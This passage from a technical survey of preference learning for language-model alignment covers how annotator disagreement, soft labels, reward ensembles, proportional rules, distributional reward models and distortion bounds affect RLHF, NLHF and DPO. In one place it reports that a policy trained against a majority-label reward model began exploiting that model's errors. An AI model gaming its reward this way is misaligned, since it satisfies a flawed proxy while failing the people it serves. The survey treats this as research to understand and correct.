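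Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model judge about separate criteria reduces inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. They report that models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained with PROSPER beat every baseline they tried on instruction following and general chat. One baseline combines checklist scores using fixed weights, whereas PROSPER repeatedly shifts weight to whichever item the current policy handles worst. That change could improve a model even if the judge's preferences never formed a cycle, so the results are clearer evidence for training on separate criteria than for PROSPER's treatment of intransitive preferences.

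## How each method treats annotator disagreement

Asking annotators about one criterion at a time removes some disagreement, but two people can still choose differently when they judge the same answers on the same criterion. How a developer should respond depends on why they differ, and a record of choices doesn't include the reason.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements are mistakes, such as when an annotator misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button. Better training and clearer interfaces can reduce these errors. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) distinguish them from "human label variation", their term for legitimate disagreement. They argue that developers can't remove this variation and shouldn't try to.

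Annotators can legitimately disagree when a prompt is ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and the larger federation of Malaysia was formed in 1963, so an annotator can defend either year. Annotators can also read a prompt the same way but want different things, such as a short answer or a thorough one.

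When 60% of the labels on a pair favour A, a developer can't tell why from the labels alone. Every careful reader might prefer A, but 80% of the labels might be blind guesses. The prompt might be ambiguous, and 60% of annotators might read it in the way that suits A. Or 60% might simply like A better. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the developer sees only a win for A or a win for B, not the 60–40 split.

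Labels from more annotators show how opinion is split but not why. To find the cause, a developer can ask annotators for their reasons, rewrite the prompt to remove any ambiguity, or ask the same annotator again, since a slip is unlikely to recur.

### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of annotator disagreement in two datasets that keep several judgements per pair. MultiPref has four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2 has three to five, who score each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair.

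| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disputes over refusals, which the table omits, were also common in MultiPref. The shares are rough because the samples were small and the three researchers who labelled them agreed only moderately with each other. The "errors" are mistakes in the answers, which some annotators missed or took less seriously. This method can't count careless labels, because a wrong click can't be detected from the text. It does show that most disputed pairs give annotators a reasonable basis for disagreeing.

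Jha's *Whose Gold?* (August 2026) compares crowdworkers' labels with experts' labels in MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each pair. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs, including pairs where one chose a winner and the other called a tie. To compare the groups without a rule for settling disagreements within each one, Jha used the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

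The 9.2% reversal rate depends on which pairs are counted. Those reversals make up about 265 pairs, or 2.5% of the dataset, but breaking ties in favour of the answer in first position raises the share of reversals to 29.8% of all pairs. Reversals also don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. If all four annotators came from a single population that split 82 to 18 on every pair, the two groups would still pick opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Jha's tests of three model judges provide somewhat better evidence of a real difference, since all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

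Both groups' labels put the six models in the same order. Differences on individual pairs largely cancel out in an average, but Jha warns against relying on this. Switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and when he resampled the pairs, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, he estimates the chance would be 86%. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so a stable ranking of models is weak evidence of the quality of the reward model's training data.

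High rates of disagreement should also be compared with the rate expected by chance. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three participants per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The study shows that people often accept several answers, but the 79% doesn't show that different cultural viewpoints are the reason.

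### A 51 to 49 split

Suppose 51% of annotators prefer X to Y, and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. The table shows how often each method returns X if the developer knows the split exactly.

| Method | Share of answers that are X |
|---|---|
| Majority labels, highest score | 100% |
| Maximal lottery without a KL penalty | 100% |
| Quantile of the fitted reward, β = 0.1 | 99% |
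| Best-of-4 on the fitted reward | 94% |
| Soft-label reward, β = 0.1 | 60% |
| IPO or NLHF, β = 0.1 | 52% |
| Calibrated ensemble, sampled by weight | 51% |
| Population-proportional rule | 51% |

Majority labels and the maximal lottery always return X, just as they would with a 99–1 split.

A soft label keeps the 0.51, and the Bradley-Terry model then needs a gap between the scores of

ln(0.51 / 0.49) = 0.04

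Training with a KL penalty multiplies this gap by 1/β, the strength of the tilt. A strength of 1 reproduces the 51–49 split. At 10, X becomes e^0.4 = 1.49 times as likely as Y, or about 60 to 40, and at 100 the split is 98 to 2. So soft labels preserve the disagreement in the reward, but how much of it remains in the policy depends on β.

When two answers, X and Y, are equally likely and annotators slightly prefer X, best-of-N returns X whenever the sample includes it, which is almost always with 16 samples. The quantile reward favors X nearly as strongly, because it gives X a quantile of 1 and Y a quantile of 0.5, however slight the preference. IPO and NLHF use win rates, which differ by only 0.01, so at the same β they barely change the probabilities of the two answers.

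Developers never know a split this exactly. If three annotators vote on the pair, their majority favours X only 51.5% of the time, so a method that always returns the majority's choice is picking almost at random.

### Soft and majority labels in practice

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same pairs with either soft labels or majority labels. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

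| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels do better in three of the four comparisons. The exception is MultiPref on RewardBench. Most RewardBench pairs have a clear right answer, so overconfidence may do less harm there. Fang and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models, and the policy trained against the majority-label model soon began to exploit that model's errors.

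Soft labels made the reward gaps smaller, as the 51–49 calculation predicts, but small gaps still don't seem to identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this using AUROC, the chance that a model gives a smaller gap to a randomly chosen divided pair than to a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Guessing scores 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on every annotator's label, which is equivalent to using soft labels, scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and 0.48.

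A fitted reward model can give two answers nearly the same score either because all the annotators find them equally good or because half love one and half love the other. A developer might want to leave the first case alone but handle the second with care.

Model judges also tend to pick a winner even when annotators disagree. With the instructions used for Arena-Hard, a judge named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and on 73.1% of those where they agreed. When annotators were divided over whether to comply with a request, the judge favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%.

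### Reward ensembles that match the split

An ensemble of reward models can represent disagreement that a single model can't. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each model in the ensemble a weight. It trains the ensemble for pairwise calibration, which means that, for each pair of answers, the combined weight of the models that score an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example, a reward model with weight 0.51 would rank X first and another with weight 0.49 would rank Y first.

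The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model. The system can then show the user several answers, let the user pick a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. Only the last option produces a random mixture.

The developer trains the reward models one at a time, fitting the first to the soft labels. After that, for each pair, the developer subtracts the ensemble's current share from the annotators' share, trains the next reward model on the difference, and readjusts all the weights. This doesn't require knowing who the annotators were. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε reward models are enough for a mean squared error of ε, however many annotators there are.

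Researchers trained ensembles of up to eight reward models, based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, the last of which uses model scores in place of human annotators. Two to four reward models were enough to predict how annotators would split on new prompts better than the best possible single reward model, and the gains tapered off at around six.

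That baseline is weak because it treats a single reward model as predicting unanimous support for the majority's choice, which gives a squared error of 0.49² = 0.24 on a 51–49 pair. A soft-label Bradley-Terry model could predict 0.51 and have no error. Even two equally weighted reward models that always contradict each other, and so predict an even split, beat the baseline whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average is 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so an ensemble could beat the baseline on those datasets without learning anything about the answers. The results on PersonalLLM (76%) and Reddit summaries (84%) are better evidence that the method works.

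The reward models in an ensemble also needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose three answers tie 50–50 in every pairing. Half the annotators might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so that B is the favourite of half the annotators. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two populations, no matter how many the developer collects.

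### Giving each favourite its share

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want the probability of outputting each answer to follow the share of annotators who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons put an upper limit on that share but don't reveal it. If only 40% of annotators prefer B to A, at most 40% can rank B first. An answer's upper limit is therefore the lowest share of annotators it wins in any of its pairwise comparisons, and the method makes each answer's probability proportional to its limit.

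With two answers, the limits equal the true shares, so the rule preserves a 51–49 split. In the split example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, and the rule returns A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the sizes of the two camps. In the cycle example, the limits add up to 1.15, and the rule returns A 39% of the time, B 26% and C 35%. This cycle can arise from a population in which 45% favour A, 30% favour B and 25% favour C, in which case C would get more than its share.

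The rule necessarily conflicts with majority voting, because Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always guarantee each group some fixed part of its share and also always choose a Condorcet winner. They therefore add a setting, s, that multiplies each limit by e^(s × limit). In the 51–49 example, s = 10 gives a 56–44 split and s = 100 gives an 88–12 split.

One test of the proportional rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Each method's score was the lowest ratio, across films, of the probability of recommending a film to the share of people who ranked it first, so 1 means perfect proportionality. The proportional rule scored 0.49, while standard RLHF and NLHF scored 0. But its recommendations beat a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF.

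Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B. On ten invented questions about favourite colours, the proportional version beat the original model 62% of the time, and DPO beat it 86% of the time. The lowest ratio was 0.09 for the proportional version and 0 for DPO, so even the proportional version gave some colour less than a tenth of its share. On ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences of different groups. When the groups differed in preferred style, the ratios were 0.50 for the proportional version and 0.38 for DPO. When they differed in expertise, the ratios were 0.14 and 0.13. The proportional version's win rates were within a percentage point of DPO's. The rule clearly changes the policy when the answers come from a short list, but these tests give only weak evidence that it does so for free text.

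Proportional rules offer some protection against strategic annotators. In the film test, a group that misreported its rankings raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 0.061 under RLHF and 0.012 under NLHF. With s = 1, the gain was below 0.001.

Paraphrases are a more practical problem. If X appears in two wordings that annotators like equally, each wording has a limit of 0.5 and Y has 0.49. The rule then returns one of the wordings of X 67% of the time. A developer who wants 51–49 would first have to merge all the paraphrases, which is hard with a language model.

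### Predicting a distribution of scores

A reward model could instead predict how much an answer's score depends on who is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion in use. Their models predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version assumes a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and fits

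P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Another version, the categorical one, predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

The developer can then choose answers by a low quantile of this distribution. An answer's 0.01 quantile is the score it would exceed under 99% of the hidden standards. This quantile is taken over the scores one answer gets under different standards, whereas QRPO's quantile reward ranks an answer among other sampled answers under a single standard.

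Suppose X has an average score of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 3, and Y has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives P(X over Y) = 0.51. The 0.01 quantile is −6.9 for X and −2.3 for Y. A developer who picks the answer with the higher 0.01 quantile therefore returns Y, the less divisive answer, even though a slim majority prefers X.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained the reward model on both halves together, without labels showing which criterion applied. They then measured how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training.

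| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

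Selecting by the low quantile cuts the rate of harmful choices by about a fifth in the bell-curve version and by nearly half in the categorical one, compared with the standard model trained on the same combined data. Accuracy falls by about 2 points in both versions. The test measures which of two answers a reward model prefers, and didn't involve training a chatbot. It also suits the method unusually well, because the hidden context is two known criteria that jailbreaks bring into conflict.

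Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the bell-curve version. Doubling every average and standard deviation changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ranking by any quantile. The ambiguity therefore matters more for KL-penalised training, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores. To set the scale, they label some answers as above or below two quality thresholds. In their best-of-N tests with this version, lower quantiles selected better answers, although another reward model graded them.

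Distributional models also detect disagreement slightly better than single scores do. Zhang and colleagues' best version, a categorical model trained on the full set of HelpSteer2 scores, reached an AUROC of 0.65. It predicted preferences with 65.9% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for Bradley-Terry with majority labels.

Using a very low quantile lets a small minority of annotators nearly veto an answer. This is useful when the minority has noticed a danger, but it also penalises an accurate answer that a few people strongly dislike.

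### When to follow the majority and when to mix

Suppose each user has the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator. In the 51–49 example, always returning X gives 51% of users the answer they prefer, while a 51–49 mixture does so for 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02%. With a 90–10 split, the figures are 90% and 82%. If the system must give one answer to a user it knows nothing about, the mixture never gives a larger share of users the answer they prefer than always returning the majority's choice.

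The argument for mixing is that a majority rule can shut out a large minority over many requests. A group that makes up 49% of users and has the same taste on every prompt would never get its preferred kind of answer. A mixture also keeps some variety, and Halpern and colleagues consider it especially valuable for stories, images and recommendations. A model can write a sad poem on one occasion and a funny one on the next without misleading anyone.

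Some decisions can't be shared out like this. Xu and colleagues compare them to a court, which has to issue one binding ruling but also records dissenting opinions. An AI system can similarly give the majority's answer and explain the objections to it.

Neither rule works well when the prompt is ambiguous. A user who asks about Malaysian independence is better served by both years and an explanation than by one year chosen at random. But developers who train or test with model judges may discourage such answers. Zhang and colleagues found six cases in the WildBench benchmark where a model asked for clarification of an ambiguous prompt, and the judge marked it down in five of them.

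A mixture can also fail the minority it is meant to help. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. A majority rule would leave the grants out. If 20% of users have low incomes, a proportional rule would mention the grants in a random fifth of its answers, and four out of five of the students who need them would still not hear about them. Asking about the student's circumstances, or adding one sentence about the grants to every answer, would work better. Comparisons alone can't show whether the benefit to these students outweighs the inconvenience to everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous.

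Random mixing is a poor way to handle factual disputes because disagreement doesn't justify giving anyone the wrong answer. If 30% of annotators believe a false claim about a drug, a proportional model repeats it to 30% of users, who can't tell that they got the minority's answer. A majority vote helps when annotators' errors are independent. For example, three annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. When many annotators share a misconception, a majority vote doesn't help, and the developer needs evidence or an expert rather than another way to count votes.

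When annotators disagree about safety, users can also exploit the randomness by asking repeatedly. Suppose 10% of annotators think a model should answer a dangerous request, and the model therefore answers it 10% of the time. Someone who asks seven times has a 52% chance of getting an answer at least once. For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues often prefer a neutral answer or, where necessary, a refusal. They note that frequent refusals make a system less useful, and that a seemingly neutral answer can still frame the question in a way that favours one side.

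## What comparisons hide about strength of preference

In the split example, 60 out of 100 annotators like A best, and nobody likes B least. Whether a developer should return A or B depends on how much each group gains or loses, which a ranking doesn't include. Suppose each annotator's utility for an answer is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for them. Both sets of utilities in the table produce exactly the rankings in the split example.

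| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilities that favour B** | | | |
| The 60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| **Utilities that favour A** | | | |
| The 60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The 40 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

In the top half, the 60 barely mind getting B, while the 40 get nothing from A. In the bottom half, the 60 get almost nothing from B, while the 40 are nearly indifferent between all three answers.

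If annotators always choose the answer they value more, the preference probabilities are the same in both halves, so a method that uses only comparisons must behave the same way in both. Always returning B gives the best average in the top half but only 48% of the best average in the bottom half. Always returning A gives the best average in the bottom half but 64% of the best average in the top half. A mixture of 59% A and 41% B gives about 79% of the best average in both halves, so randomising can protect against not knowing how strongly people feel.

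### What inconsistent choices reveal

People sometimes choose the answer they value less, and they do so more often when the two answers are close. This makes their mistakes informative. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, u:

P(this person picks A over B) = σ(κ · (u(A) − u(B)))

Here κ is the sharpness of the choices. With κ = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99.3% of the time, but picks an answer worth 0.1 more than the other only 62% of the time.

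This is enough to distinguish the two halves of the table. With the utilities that favour B, the 60 who prefer A often pick B by mistake and the 40 who prefer B hardly ever pick A, so A wins only 38% of its comparisons with B. With the utilities that favour A, A wins 74%. In both cases, the answer with the higher average utility also beats C, so a fitted reward model and the maximal lottery both return that answer.

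The inference assumes that mistakes indicate weak preference. Unless the developer can measure each person's κ separately, annotators who rush will seem to have weaker preferences than careful ones, even when their preferences are equally strong.

Even if everyone has the same κ, a developer can't recover average utility exactly from the combined choices. Halpern and colleagues explain that this would require a linear choice curve. If every extra 0.1 of utility raised the choice probability by the same amount, the average probability would depend only on the average gap in utility. But the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. With κ = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the probability from 50% to 62%, while a gap of 1 raises it only to 99%.

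If 62% of choices favour X over Y, everyone might value X 0.1 more than Y, or a quarter of people might value it 1 more while the rest are indifferent. The average gap is 0.1 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. Collecting labels from more people measures the 62% more precisely but doesn't distinguish these cases. Collecting many repeated choices from each person would show which is right, because the developer could then fit each person's utilities separately.

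### The lower bound on distortion

Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose because this information is missing. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method obtains, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of that.

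Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.53 for κ = 5 and 5.00 for κ = 10.

The proof uses a population in which every pair of answers ties. With κ = 5, suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with any other, the 20% nearly always pick it, and the 80% pick the other slightly more often than not. The result is almost a tie, and a small adjustment to the shares makes it exact. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20 and each of the others about 0.08. The ratio between them is about 2.5, and it approaches the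 formula's 2.53 as the 0.1 shrinks towards 0 and the shares are adjusted to keep the tie. But every comparison splits evenly whichever answer is special, so a method can only guess which one it is, and with many answers it will almost always guess wrong.

The bound rises with κ because sharper choices follow each person's ranking more closely and contain less information about strength of preference. In the limit, people never make mistakes, and the developer faces the same problem as in the two halves of the table.

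Collecting several comparisons from each person doesn't remove the bound unless the method takes into account which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any rule, such as the Borda rule or maximal lotteries, that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer by majority. An answer that a small group loves and everyone else mildly dislikes can lose every majority contest and still have the highest average utility.

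### Why NLHF matches the bound

NLHF, which trains a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average, achieves exactly this distortion, so no method has a better worst-case guarantee from one comparison per person. The proof replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line bound. For each person and any two answers x and y,

P(x over y) − 0.5 ≤ κ · (u(x)/4 − ℓ · u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 0.5)/κ

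With κ = 5, the right-hand side is 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y). This expression is linear in u(x) and u(y), so the inequality still holds after averaging over people and over two policies' answers.

Let x come from the NLHF policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. NLHF wins at least half of its comparisons with every permitted policy, so the left-hand side is at least 0. Therefore 1.25 times NLHF's average utility is at least 0.493 times the best average, which means the best average is at most 2.53 times NLHF's.

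The argument works for any reference policy, any limit on the KL divergence and any way of sampling pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing. It also covers the usual version of NLHF, which has a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, but the benchmark is then the best policy that stays at least as close to the reference policy as NLHF does. This standard is lenient because a method that never changed the reference policy would meet it perfectly, as Gölz and colleagues point out.

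### The weaker guarantees for RLHF and DPO

Without a KL limit, RLHF returns the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of NLHF's, which is 6.4 when κ = 5. With three or more answers, RLHF's distortion is strictly higher than NLHF's, and for large κ it is at least about twice as high. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two methods produce the same policy in this idealised setting.

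A KL limit can make matters much worse. Suppose κ = 5 and the population has the following utilities.

| Share of people | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

People choose X over Y 71% of the time. But if Z is 150 times as common in the comparison pool as X or Y, nearly all the data on X and Y comes from comparisons with Z. Y wins 3.6% of these and X wins 3.2%, because 3% of people almost always pick Y over Z. The fitted reward model therefore ranks Y above X.

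This mistake is harmless if the policy can return Z, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. It matters when Z is so rare under the reference policy that the KL limit effectively rules it out. Between X and Y, RLHF then chooses Y, which has less than a sixth of X's average utility. NLHF would choose X, because it uses the direct comparison.

The damage grows exponentially with κ, because the group needed to put Y ahead shrinks as κ grows. With κ = 10 and X worth 0.1 to the majority, 0.016% of the population is enough to put Y ahead, even though X's average utility is more than 600 times Y's. If the developer chooses the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of κ.

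The example requires a large mismatch between the comparison pool and the reference policy. Many developers sample both answers from the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can still have exponential distortion in that case. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, examines this mismatch and analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. The paper describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner", so the exponential result shouldn't be taken as a judgement of RLHF in general.

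### What the worst case implies for typical data

A distortion of 2.5 means that no method can rule out losing 60% of the available utility using only one comparison per person and no further assumptions. It isn't an estimate of what a typical system loses. The population used to prove the lower bound is also very unusual, since every pair ties and a minority cares at least ten times as much as everyone else.

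The ratio can also make a loss look larger than it is. In the example with κ = 5, a method that misses the special answer gets 0.08 instead of 0.20, a loss of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.5 to every utility in that example would leave the choices and the loss unchanged but lower the ratio from 2.5 to 1.2.

Losses are smaller when people roughly agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare the best single policy with an ideal in which every person gets their own favourite answer. If the difference in average utility is D, and no permitted policy beats the trained one on average, the trained policy loses at most

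(distortion bound − 1) · D

With κ = 5, that is 1.53 · D. In the split example, everyone's favourite is worth 1, so D is 0.06 with the utilities that favour B and 0.04 with those that favour A. NLHF is therefore guaranteed an average of at least 0.85 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, and it reaches 0.94 and 0.96. If almost everyone has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to return it, the distortion approaches 1.

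A policy can do well on average across the population and still do badly for one group. Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, learns a policy that responds to a user's group memberships, and it gives each group the guarantee that NLHF gives the population, even when the groups overlap. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. Both figures are well below 2.5, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among a language model's answers.

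So the bounds support the conclusion that a fitted reward model is riskier when the answers in the comparison pool are very different from those the AI will give. They don't show whether NLHF would serve users better than RLHF on a particular dataset.

### The sign estimator

Another way to avoid the lower bound is to assume something about how people differ. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For example, if some people prefer X to Y by 0.3 more than average, equally many prefer it by 0.3 less.

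Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. If two answers have the same average utility, equal numbers of people prefer each one, so the preference probability is exactly 0.5. Raising one answer's average pushes the probability that people prefer it above 0.5. The size of the majority is still a distorted measure of the gap in utility.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit doesn't take advantage of this, because its cross-entropy loss is lowest when its predictions match the sizes of the majorities. Aouad and colleagues work out the resulting bias for utilities that are linear in an answer's features, when the differences between compared answers follow a bell curve. In that case, the fit averages people's utilities, weighting each person by the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is their chance of picking a given answer. This gives less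 weight to people who feel more strongly. Someone who is torn on a pair contributes 0.25, while someone who would pick the same answer 99 times out of 100 contributes about 0.01.

The sign estimator instead uses a classification loss, which counts the comparisons in which the chosen answer has the lower score. Minimizing this loss finds the scores that agree with as many choices as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps between them. Because the loss is flat almost everywhere, its gradient can't guide training, so Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that they gradually sharpen into a step. They prove that under symmetry the method ranks answers by average utility, and that in the linear case its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

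Symmetry can fail in just the cases where strength of preference matters most. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer the first of two options and 30% strongly prefer the second. If the 70% gain 1 from the first option and the 30% lose 10, in units where κ is 1, the first option wins 51% of comparisons but lowers average utility by 2.3. They use the example to show that RLHF can choose the wrong option, but the sign estimator and NLHF would choose the same one, because they also favor the option that wins more than half of the comparisons.

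A majority preference cycle is also evidence against the assumption. If majorities always follow average utility, they can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a cycle that persists with more annotators means that people's utilities aren't symmetric or their choices don't follow the assumed model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of these answers, estimated each persona's chance of preferring one response to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a linear utility to each persona's estimates, generated noisy choices from these utilities, and treated the average utility as the truth. The standard fit disagreed with the population's true preference on about 12% of pairs and the sign estimator on about 8%. The angle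 between the estimated and true average utilities was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each, even though that method used information about which choices came from the same persona.

The simulated population wasn't symmetric, so the method can help even when its assumption fails. But the personas were fairly alike, with choice probabilities that differed by 10 percentage points on average, and all the preferences came from one model's imitation of people. The experiment also didn't train a policy on the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show whether such a policy would serve people better.

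### Asking for more than one choice

A developer can also ask each annotator to judge the same pair twice. When choices split evenly between X and Y, the repeated answers show whether annotators are indifferent or strongly divided, which one comparison per person can't show. Indifferent annotators will give the same answer about half the time, and those with strong preferences nearly always will. In practice, the second question should use a similar pair, because people may remember their first choice.

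Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person can be enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's known features, that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude, and that the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the second assumption rules out some people caring more overall than others.

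One comparison per person still doesn't reveal how utilities are spread around the average. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of preferences. To use this result, the developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person, which preference datasets usually don't record.

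Asking annotators for the best of three answers can reveal information that pairwise comparisons miss. When A, B and C tie in every pairing, B could be nobody's favourite or the favourite of half the annotators. If annotators choose the best of the three, B gets no votes in the first case and half the votes in the second. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a general version of this limit for utilities that follow bell curves, where pairwise choices can't show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. The paper argues for best-of-three questions instead. Even those can't determine the overall scale of the utilities, since doubling everyone's utilities changes none of the choices in this model.

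Halpern and colleagues note that the time someone takes to choose can reflect the intensity of their preference, so a developer could learn about strength without asking extra questions. With AI answers, though, annotators spend much of that time reading. The developer would have to adjust for the length of the answers and each annotator's reading speed, and a long pause might only mean that the annotator took a break.

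Ratings show strength of preference most directly, because someone who gives A a 5 and B a 1 has said that the gap is large. But ratings are hard to compare across people, because annotators use the same scale differently. Stretching everyone's ratings to the same range would remove those differences, but it would also remove real differences in how much the choice matters to each person. In the bottom half of the table, the 40 value the answers at 0.9, 1 and 0.95. Stretching these values to fill the range from 0 to 1 turns them into 0, 1 and 0.5, and reduces A's lead over B from 0.50 to 0.14.

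Graded comparisons are probably the easiest improvement to make. Ge and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, one comparison that also records whether the preference is strong is as informative as two ordinary ones. Some interfaces already collect these grades, but developers usually discard them before training. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so graded comparisons share some of the weakness of ratings. A developer could have every annotator grade a few of the same pairs to see how much their use of the scale differs. This wouldn't show whether an annotator who often answers "much better" feels more strongly or just uses the phrase more freely.

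## Errors in the judge under strong selection

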